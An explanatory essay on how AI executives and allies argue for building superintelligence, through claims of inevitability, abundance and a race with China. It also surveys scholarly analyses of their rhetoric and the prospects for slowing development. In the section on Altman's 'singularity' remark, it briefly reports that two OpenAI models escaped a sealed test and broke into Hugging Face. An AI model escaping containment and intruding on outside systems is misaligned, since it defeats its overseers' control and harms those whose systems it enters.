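# Inevitability, Abundance and the Race with China: How the AI Industry Argues for Superintelligence

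## What do AI developers and their allies say about superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made it an explicit goal. Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT maker OpenAI, has written that the company is turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Safe Superintelligence Inc., a start-up, describes superintelligence as its only product. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes both companies and names Meta and Alibaba among the established firms with the same ambition.

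AI developers and their allies defend building superintelligence with three claims: that it is coming whatever anyone decides, that it will bring enormous benefits, and that China will get there first if the United States holds back. Company heads make these claims most often, in long essays on their own websites. Investors make them too, above all the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) cast regulators as an obstacle to progress. Some former employees also make them in essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, once a researcher at OpenAI, laid out the strategic case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Government officials, including President Donald Trump, repeat the claims in simpler language.

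Many of these speakers stand to gain if the public believes them. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on how fast AI should advance. A financial interest is a good reason to want independent support for a claim, though it does not make the claim false.

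### What the words mean

There is no agreed definition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, organised a well-known petition against building it, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The petition's introductory note describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the note's.

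Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even vaguer term. It usually means a system about as capable as humans across most intellectual work, and Amadori and colleagues describe it as AI that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. By contrast, *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) includes consciousness and emotions in the concept, which would put AGI much further off and perhaps out of reach. Altman has written that OpenAI knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but readers need to know OpenAI's definition to interpret this claim.

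AI developers and their allies describe superintelligence differently, so two people who both say it is near may disagree about what is coming. Amodei writes about "powerful AI", or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* summarizes this as five properties: the system is smarter than top humans in most domains, acts on its own over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and runs much faster than people do. This goes well beyond the usual sense of AGI, and on some definitions it is already superintelligence. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, treats superintelligence as a matter of degree. It asks how far AI should exceed human intelligence and proposes tracking the distance partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.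 Trump uses the word as another name for AI in general, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* critically notes.

### The three claims

The inevitability claim is that the means of building superintelligence are so widespread, and the rewards so great, that somebody will build it regardless of what any public, government or company decides. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return.

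The abundance argument is that superintelligence will bring so much wealth, health and knowledge that delaying it is itself harmful, because people will die or stay poor who otherwise would not. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could "create a world of abundance and empowerment", and that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei argued for a slower pace in the same essay, so a person can believe in the abundance without wanting maximum speed.

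According to the China-race claim, China is racing to the same goal and will win, with grave results, if the United States slows down. Trump answered a proposed slowdown in September 2026 with "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The argument that coming second would be far worse in AI than in most industries rests on what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so a small lead will grow and no rival will be able to close it. The leader will use that lead to build weapons and defences, including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and will then be able to disarm its opponents easily. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could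 be decisive". Each step is a conjecture, and the argument assumes that the winner can keep its own superintelligence under control.

### Forecast, promise and imperative

These claims need different kinds of support. Altman's "the takeoff has started" is a forecast, which evidence about chips, money and the rate of research progress can support or refute. "A world of abundance" is a promise. Whether it comes true depends on who controls the technology and who receives the proceeds, which even a perfect forecast of the arrival date would not settle. "We must do it first" is an imperative, and justifying it takes both a forecast and a judgement about what is worth wanting and at what risk.

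Taken strictly, the claim that superintelligence is inevitable gives nobody a reason to hurry. If it arrives whatever anyone does, a company changes nothing by joining in or staying out. The urgency comes from a different claim, that it matters who builds superintelligence first or how carefully they do it. Anyone who believes that already accepts that a good part of the outcome depends on people's choices.

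Predicting superintelligence is a weaker claim than calling it inevitable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", but in the same post he called it "lazy" to treat it as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He added a day later that "this path is not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Wang was forecasting where the industry's "default path" leads and saying that the industry could leave it. He was also promoting Meta's safety record at the time, and he did not say that Meta would stop.

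AI developers sometimes combine a forecast, a promise and an imperative in one sentence. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes safe AI is possible. If a pause is infeasible, he does not need to show that it is undesirable, but he presumably argued both because readers may doubt either one.

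### "China will build it anyway"

Proponents often combine these claims, answering an objection to one with another. In the best-known exchange, critics say that superintelligence is dangerous and proponents reply that China will build it anyway.

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI that also argues that stopping its development is not feasible. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted its description of a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei wrote that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He argued that nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because the prize is too valuable and there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal.

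Some of these three assertions could be true and others false. It is easy to believe that a single company's refusal achieves little. Whether a joint refusal by the democracies would achieve little depends on how close China is and how much it relies on foreign chips, and Amodei himself proposed slowing China by a few years by denying it chips and chipmaking equipment. The argument depends most on the last assertion, about enforcement, which he covered in half a sentence.

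In September, critics used the race with China as an argument against Amodei, who now wanted the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. He called this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems advance without stopping AI altogether. He had tried to head off the objection by arguing that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed tighter controls on chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump still answered that whoever wins AI wins, and an article by Leavy (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

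The appeal to a race with China answers the safety objection only if the danger depends on who builds superintelligence. A machine that no one can control is just as dangerous if Americans own it. Amadori and colleagues trace the disagreement to control. People who fear losing the race assume that the winner will control what it builds, and people who fear extinction deny this. Amodei responds that careful builders run smaller risks than careless ones, and that a lead gives them time to be careful. That is a reasonable argument, but it requires the leader to use its lead for caution rather than more speed, and he has also described a financial incentive of trillions of dollars a year to do the opposite.

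Speakers can use the other claims in the same way to avoid objections. A speaker can answer someone who doubts that China is close by saying that delay will lead to deaths, and answer someone who says that the public does not want superintelligence by saying that it is coming regardless. It is fine to make several arguments for a conclusion if each can withstand the objections to it, but it is a problem when a speaker moves to the next argument without answering the objection to the last one.

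### Determinism, framing and prophecy

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Amodei came close to it when he wrote that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". His remark that other companies will build what one declines to build is a different claim because it concerns competitors' choices, which rules can change. Karpf objects to determinism on these grounds, arguing that money shapes how new technologies develop and that regulation changes where the money is. People outside the industry also hold the determinist view. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) found it among both enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction. They cite a 2022 comparison by Bareis and Katzenbach in which policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany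 all presented AI as inevitable.

Framing means presenting a question so that some considerations stand out and others fade. Amodei's September plan proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei presented these steps as a way to gain time to make AI safe. Leavy presented them as a gift to Beijing, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, presented them as an American attempt to hold back China's AI. None of them had to say anything false about the plan to do so. Pollsters also make a framing choice when they decide whether to ask about safety rules alone or to ask a trade-off question, which makes respondents choose between safety rules and a lead over China.

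Predictions that superintelligence is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, because people act on them. An investor who expects superintelligence funds it, a legislator who thinks it unstoppable does not try to stop it, and an engineer who thinks others will build it anyway joins the most careful company building it. Anthropic's founding strategy partly fits this pattern. Amodei wrote that a responsible company in the lead can pull its rivals toward safer practice, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Bareis and Katzenbach describe a related effect, "lock-in", in which investments require returns and promises have to be kept. The idea relies on what scholars call sociotechnical imaginaries, shared visions of a desirable future that a technology is supposed to bring, which people perform in public until institutions plan around them. It is hard to say how much of AI's progress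 these expectations explain, because cheaper computing and the ordinary pursuit of profit push in the same direction. If superintelligence does arrive, that will not prove it was inevitable, since the expectations may have helped bring it about.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the petition mentioned above. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore remain even if every expert declared the technology safe but the public still opposed it.

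Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, counted more than 50,000 names soon after the launch. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The signatories do not ask for a halt to AI as a whole. Many praise AI tools for medicine, energy or education and object to superintelligence in particular.

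The two-line text does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, whether buy-in means a poll, a vote or a law, or whether the public in question is American, Chinese or everyone. The signatories also do not quite agree on what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which fits the condition about safety better than the one about public buy-in.

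The condition about the public is the one that conflicts with the three claims. Asking for people's consent assumes that they can refuse and that refusing would have an effect. If the inevitability claim is right, a refusal cannot last. If the China-race claim is right, one country's refusal only leaves the decision to another country's government. The abundance claim leaves people able to refuse but makes refusing seem cruel to the sick and the poor. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, in the announcement by Hardin.

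Developers have since begun to talk about public consent themselves. "Society must have a say in how this technology is used," Amodei wrote in September 2026, and OpenAI declared in November that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. These offers cover how the technology is used and how capable it becomes, but not whether to keep building it. OpenAI answered that question itself earlier in the same statement, calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It promised that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, but it named nobody outside the company to judge when building it would do so.

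## How do the essays make superintelligence sound inevitable?

Company heads seldom argue at length that superintelligence is inevitable. In most of their essays they treat its arrival as settled and discuss what will follow, which leaves a sceptical reader with little argument to dispute. Altman does this in two essays and in remarks on a podcast in July 2026, Amodei in one essay, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in an open letter. Scholars have tried to work out how the language of the 2024 essays creates the impression of inevitability, but their methods have weaknesses.

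### The wording of the forecasts

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) thought it possible that superintelligence would arrive "in a few thousand days", adding that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". Both hedges concern only the date. If "a few thousand" means three to five thousand, superintelligence would arrive between December 2032 and June 2038, but because Altman allows that it may take longer, no date could prove him wrong. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises set so far ahead, and left so vague, that nobody can check them in the present. Fox Business left out Altman's "possible" in its headline, *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*.

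Altman said he was confident because "deep learning worked". Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is the method behind current AI models, and he observed that it had improved predictably as developers added computing power. Based on this record, he promised that "we will solve the remaining problems." Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted that AI systems still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to run. Past success with scaling is good evidence that more scaling will help, but much weaker evidence that developers will solve the problems scaling does not.

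Some of Altman's forecasts are easier to check. In testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he was "confident" that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. To make that forecast testable, OpenAI would first have to say what it will count as AGI.

By June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman was writing that the takeoff had started. He hedged his predictions for particular years, writing that 2026 "will likely see" systems with novel insights and that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world. But he wrote without qualification that technological progress "will keep accelerating". He also addressed readers who saw little change around them, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". On this account, a takeoff feels like ordinary life to the people living through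 it, so the absence of upheaval cannot count as evidence against it.

In the same essay, Altman wrote that abundance requires "good governance", that developers must solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term), and that society has to set "broad bounds" on use. These conditions concern what happens with superintelligence, not whether to build it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was the opposite. A reader can agree with that objection and still believe that superintelligence is coming.

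In his letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that he had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that the improvement was slow "but undeniable", as VentureBeat reported. Readers had to take his word for this, since the improvement was happening inside Meta. He concluded that "developing superintelligence is now in sight", then called it "an open question what we will direct superintelligence towards", as quoted by TipRanks. He was inviting readers to discuss the purpose of superintelligence after telling them it was coming. He also presented it as part of a long history in which technology has "steadily freed much of humanity to focus less on subsistence", according to SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025).

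A year later Altman went further. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, quote him as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and expecting it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the word "singularity" in a 2005 book, and Fortune (2026) reports that he forecast human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. Those dates could turn out to be wrong, but Altman's claim is harder to test. He had already written that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and would feel manageable, so it is hard to say what anyone would observe if he were mistaken about being in it. He was speaking off the cuff, though, so this one phrase is limited evidence of his view.

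### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and politics, developed the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries by studying states. These imaginaries are shared and publicly performed visions of a desirable future. Their cases included the US government, which promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" programme, and South Korea, which built its picture of national development around nuclear energy.

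Such a vision combines a forecast with a judgement about how people ought to live. It also needs a speaker whom others expect to act. Investors and ministers may change their plans when the head of a leading AI company predicts the end of disease, but no institution does so when an anonymous blogger predicts it. Once enough institutions have adopted the vision, people stop noticing the choices it depends on, and the future it describes begins to look like the only possible one.

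*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the idea to companies by comparing *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a few weeks later. Democratic states answer to their citizens for the futures they promote, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no such formal duty. Barkett concedes that the two essays are only attempts to establish an imaginary. Showing that they succeeded would require evidence about readers.

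### Barkett's four operations

Barkett finds four rhetorical operations in both essays. One is the "self-exemption move", in which a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei says he has avoided talking about AI's benefits because company heads who do can sound like propagandists, and he dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then forecasts the elimination of most cancer, a doubling of the human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy, an "eternal 1991". Barkett argues that Amodei's disclaimers, unlike ordinary hedges, do not narrow the claims that follow them.

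Altman is a weaker example, because admitting that a technology has risks is different from denying that one is a prophet. Barkett calls Altman's remark that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" his "single concession to risk", but Altman also warned that people might fight wars over AI if chips stayed scarce, and he expected a significant change in labour markets.

Barkett calls the second operation "teleological naturalization", which means presenting AGI as the next stage of history. Altman writes that technology brought humanity from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then the Industrial Age, and that a path now leads to the Intelligence Age. This sequence makes the next age seem like something people don't vote on. Barkett reads the word "path" as implying that the destination exists whether or not anyone goes there, and the phrase "deep learning worked" makes years of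 investment decisions sound like a fact of nature.

Altman's next lines complicate this reading. He expands "deep learning worked" into fifteen words that end with "and we dedicated increasing resources to it", which Barkett does not quote. The path he describes is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". So Altman does say that progress depended on choices, but he never considers that people might choose differently from now on.

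The evidence from Amodei fits less well. Barkett relies on a passage in which Amodei writes that simple moral intuitions lead "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency" to the rule of law and democracy. That passage is about political values, and Amodei stops short of calling those outcomes inevitable. It shows that he believes history has a direction, but it does not claim that AGI must arrive.

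Barkett uses the term "qualified acknowledgment" for admitting a risk and then making it part of the optimistic case. Altman, for example, concedes that AI will change labour markets but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He adds that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw the modern world would think its prosperity unimaginable. The comparison treats worried readers as people who cannot yet see how well things will turn out. It leaves out the years when the lamplighter has lost one living and not yet found another, which are the years that worry people.

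Finally, "implicit indispensability" makes the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors. The meaning of "we" shifts from humanity to the company. In Altman's essay, "we" learned over thousands of years to turn sand into chips, and "we" also put resources into deep learning, which only a few companies did. Because both men describe the sick and the poor as the main beneficiaries, anyone who wants to hold back has to answer for their suffering. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and Barkett reads this restraint as part of the technique.

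That last reading is hard to disprove, because a critic would have called it self-promotion if Amodei had named Anthropic on every page. Later texts do discuss the writer's own company. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" and says the whole industry is building "a brain for the world", while Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with rivals that focus on automating work.

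Barkett argues that because OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have reasons to sound different, the pattern their leaders' essays share probably comes from the position the companies occupy rather than from the leaders' personalities. Two essays from the same autumn cannot establish this. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, and that there is no comparable company to serve as a negative case. A study of two AI companies also cannot rule out that chief executives in other industries write about the future in the same way.

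### Fourteen texts and two formulas

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) used a larger sample and tried to quantify the language. It defines the doctrine as an excessive trust in technology's superiority at solving complex social problems, with four components: seeing social issues as technical ones, looking for single fixes, believing technology is better than the alternatives, and having a near-religious faith in its power.

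He first defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people, made up of the chief executives and chief technology officers of the chipmaker Nvidia and the five largest generative AI companies by market share, the managing partners of four large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. In March 2025 he searched Google for book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017 on technology's effects on society, and found 32. He scored each author on the number of words and publication dates, kept the seven who scored above 0.5, and chose two texts from each. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman. Musk had written nothing eligible, and Zuckerberg was not among the seven.

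Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. Twelve codes mark expressions of the doctrine, such as "Utopian Future" and "Progress Driver", and matching codes mark sentences that contradict them. Ten more record how a writer responds to a concern about AI, for instance by acknowledging it, refuting it or dismissing it. He counted each code per thousand words, multiplied the count by a weight of one or two, and added up the results for and against the doctrine. Two formulas summarise each text:

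adherence = PRO − ANTI

balance = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

His worked example is an imaginary text of 2,000 words. Six sentences are coded "Progress Driver", which has a weight of two, and four are coded "Prioritization of Efficiency", which has a weight of one. That gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points per thousand words. If responses to concerns add 2 points in the doctrine's favour, PRO is 10. If contradictions and admitted risks give an ANTI of 1 + 4 = 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 / 15, or about 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a wholly one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one, so this text leans towards the doctrine but gives the other side a fair amount of room.

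Pérez-Urbina found that the two most common expressions of the doctrine, the promise of a utopian future and the "Progress Driver" code, appeared together in 10 of the 14 texts. He also found that in 13 texts the writers admitted risks but always managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured the doctrine. Andreessen admitted no risks in the fourteenth, his manifesto.

The authors differed widely in their support for the doctrine. Both of Andreessen's texts were strongly and one-sidedly in favour, and *The Intelligence Age* had one of the highest scores. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored heavily against. Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine between their two texts. Pichai, for example, was slightly against it in 2020, when he was explaining why Google wanted AI regulation, and strongly for it by 2025. Suleyman moved away from it after the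 launch of ChatGPT.

The figure of 10 out of 14 supports the claim that these executives regularly combine great promises with a view of technology as the main engine of history, but it does not show that 10 of them call superintelligence inevitable. The "Progress Driver" code covers any sentence that presents technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. It therefore applies both to writers who think refusing technology is impossible and to writers who think technology matters most but people could still refuse it. Some of the texts also predate the present race and concern AI or technology in general.

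Pérez-Urbina is the only author and reports no second coder, so it is unclear whether another reader would label the sentences the same way. The weights also depend on his judgement. Refuting a concern counts in favour of the doctrine, however good the refutation is, and so does reporting other people's criticism, while admitting a risk directly counts against it. An essay's length also affects how much each sentence changes its score. By Barkett's estimates Altman's essay has about 1,000 words and Amodei's about 10,000, so one extra sentence with a weight of two moves Altman's score by two points and Amodei's by a fifth of a point. The shifts over time rest on two texts per author, and Pérez-Urbina warns that a difference may reflect a change of audience more than a change of mind. He offers the scores as a guide to closer reading and does not claim that they measure belief.

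### Amodei's hedges

Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree about *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett thinks the hedges make Amodei's prophecy more credible without weakening it. Pérez-Urbina classes the essay as "Benign Techno-Optimism", a kind of writing whose author tempers utopian hopes by proposing remedies other than technology and by directly contradicting the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. But he wonders whether this milder optimism might also help keep the industry in charge of its own oversight.

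Barkett distinguishes real hedges from decorative ones by whether they narrow the claims that follow. Some of Amodei's hedges do. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. After weighing these, he guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That is a huge claim, but it has a ceiling and he gives reasons for it. He then weakens the ceiling by saying he is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period. He also treats the survival of democracy as a fight its supporters could lose, but then uses the phrase "eternal 1991" to describe their victory as permanent.

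Amodei's plainest statement about inevitability comes early in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explains why he usually talks about risks. He writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, unless the risks derail everything, because market forces drive them, whereas people can do a great deal about the risks. Barkett mentions this statement only in passing. It is more careful than Altman's "we'll get there", since Amodei gives a cause and an exception, and laws can change market forces. But Amodei also calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, which would make the good future the default and the task to remove the obstacles to it.

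By January 2026, Dario Amodei was less guarded, writing that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. That was decades before Anthropic existed, so his account leaves out the company's own choices.

### Inevitability as a company strategy

Critics made this complaint about Silicon Valley before ChatGPT. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff used "inevitabilism" for the doctrine that computing would spread into every part of life and collect data there, whatever people wanted. She argued that the doctrine concealed the business strategy behind the technology and discouraged people from resisting it.

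Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) make a similar case about OpenAI in *The Power of Inevitability*, a study of 44 texts including blog posts, congressional testimony, leaked emails, podcasts and magazine journalism. They argue that OpenAI's leaders present the company as both the creator of AGI and its gatekeeper, and describe various bad outcomes as inevitable unless OpenAI prevents them. The company also asks for regulation on terms that suit it. In 2025, for example, it warned that an estimated $175 billion waiting to be invested in AI would flow to China-backed projects if the United States did not attract it.

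The best evidence that the essays treat superintelligence as inevitable is a 2023 post by Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The three wrote that superintelligence is "inherently part of the technological path we are on" and that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Unlike most of the essays, the post gives reasons, saying that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that more and more groups are trying. Evidence about costs, chips and enforcement can test these claims, but the phrase about the technological path is determinism, which no evidence could test.

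Nieborg and colleagues conclude that people who call AI inevitable are expressing a wish more than reporting a fact. They reason that calling something inevitable requires knowing all the possible options, which nobody can. That standard is too strict, since a forecaster can reasonably call something nearly certain without listing every alternative. Their short conference paper also does not explain how they chose or coded the 44 texts, and the collection mixes OpenAI's own words with those of journalists writing about the company.

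### What would count against these readings?

"Will" is the ordinary English future tense, and people who dread superintelligence use it as freely as people who promote it, so interpretations that rest on single words are weak. In one passage, Pérez-Urbina treats Altman's "can have" and "can be" as near-certainties because of the confident tone around them. He also misquotes the sentence, writing "to an unimaginable degree today" where Altman promised prosperity "to a degree that seems unimaginable today". Grosser (2024) blacked out most of Altman's essay to make an artwork, *The Intelligence Age*, which shows how much selection can change a text's meaning. What remains includes "accelerated", "and much more" and "becomes mostly a tool for rich people". Altman had used the last phrase to warn about what would happen if the world built too few chips.

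A better test is whether the writer names a decision that could prevent or delay superintelligence and treats it as a real possibility. Altman's two essays fail because he admits doubt about dates and side effects but not about whether superintelligence will arrive. Zuckerberg's open question also fails because it concerns only how superintelligence will be used. Amodei's 2024 exception comes closer, but it is about a disaster that might stop AI rather than a decision to stop it. Alexandr Wang of Meta passed in November 2026 when he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". Amodei partly passed that autumn, when he treated the speed of progress as something companies and governments could choose but still called a pause infeasible. These later texts are evidence against the idea that running an AI company forces a person to write as though superintelligence were inevitable.

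None of the scholars surveyed or interviewed readers. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both acknowledge this and call for studies of how audiences respond. The responses already on record come from people who write about such essays professionally or make art from them, and they were mostly unconvinced. Investors, legislators and ordinary readers may have reacted quite differently, and closer analysis of Altman's verbs can't show how they reacted.

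## Could the building of superintelligence be stopped or delayed?

Most of the essays take the arrival of superintelligence for granted, but there is a serious argument, independent of their rhetoric, that nobody can prevent it. Many groups have the skill to try building it, researchers publish their methods, the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, and no authority governs everyone who might try. Superintelligence would also be worth an enormous amount to whoever built it, so if one group declines, another will take its place.

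### Why stopping looks hard

This argument rests mainly on competition. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that whenever a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. A company's leaders can therefore believe that everyone would be safer going slower and still refuse to slow down first. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

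Rodriguez expects the pressure to grow as AI systems take over AI research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers do. If a rival automated all of its research, a company that paused for a month could fall several months behind. She admits nobody knows whether automated research would speed up like that.

The methods also spread. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power. Borretti (2026) observes in *On Inevitability* that the leading companies have adopted the same techniques at about the same time, from scaling up pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) to fine-tuning with human feedback and then to reasoning models. He takes this as a sign of how small the field is. It also suggests that no company keeps a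 good method to itself for long.

Borretti rejects inevitability but gives a good long-run argument for it. Evolution produced the brain without being able to plan ahead or undo earlier steps. Engineers can do both, so machines will probably do the brain's work better and more cheaply one day. Given enough time, competition should favour whatever is smart, fast and cheap.

This shows that a halt would be difficult, but anyone who claims it is impossible would also have to rule out every way companies or governments could act together.

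### A few companies and their chips

Borretti replies mainly by asking, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly and hire from the same small pool of researchers. He argues that nuclear proliferation would once have looked much more inevitable, because Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb and even North Korea built one. By contrast, only the United States and China are in the AI race.

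His count of companies is probably too low. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026 and claimed first place on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is a repost and a weak source. If the companies in third and fourth place trail by a few months, stopping the two leaders buys a few months. Concentration also reflects today's prices, and if costs keep falling, more groups will be able to afford what only a few can afford now. So Borretti gives a good reason to think that a handful of decisions could slow the frontier at present, but a weaker one to think that they could hold it for good. He also says that these companies have little political power to oppose regulation. That is hard to believe of Anthropic, which was preparing a share listing worth an expected two trillion dollars or more, according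 to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Anthropic has called computing power the most important ingredient in frontier models and credited American export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in computing power. Anthropic benefits when those controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But if governments can deny chips to China, they can presumably also limit how American companies use them.

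However, a limit on computing power would become less effective as AI models became more efficient. Rodriguez compares it to limiting how much fuel a car can use, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. DeepSeek's model is an example of such a gain in efficiency.

US restrictions on frontier developers in 2026 make it hard to claim that no government can tell such a company what to do. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been completely suspended for several weeks under export controls. These measures governed access to finished models, however, and left companies free to train new ones.

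### Technologies that people held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) disputes the assumption that the world builds whatever it can. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that people "make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people suppose. In one of her examples, a valuable technology was delayed without anyone restraining it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that she guesses people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including the two most often compared with AI.

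The first is recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines that prohibited some of the work. They did this voluntarily, before any accident. But they were a small community, mostly in universities and dependent on public grants, and few of them had fortunes at stake, whereas AI companies answer to investors who expect a return. The moratorium also lasted less than a year and ended with most of the work allowed to resume, so it is a precedent for a conditional delay but a poor one for a permanent ban.

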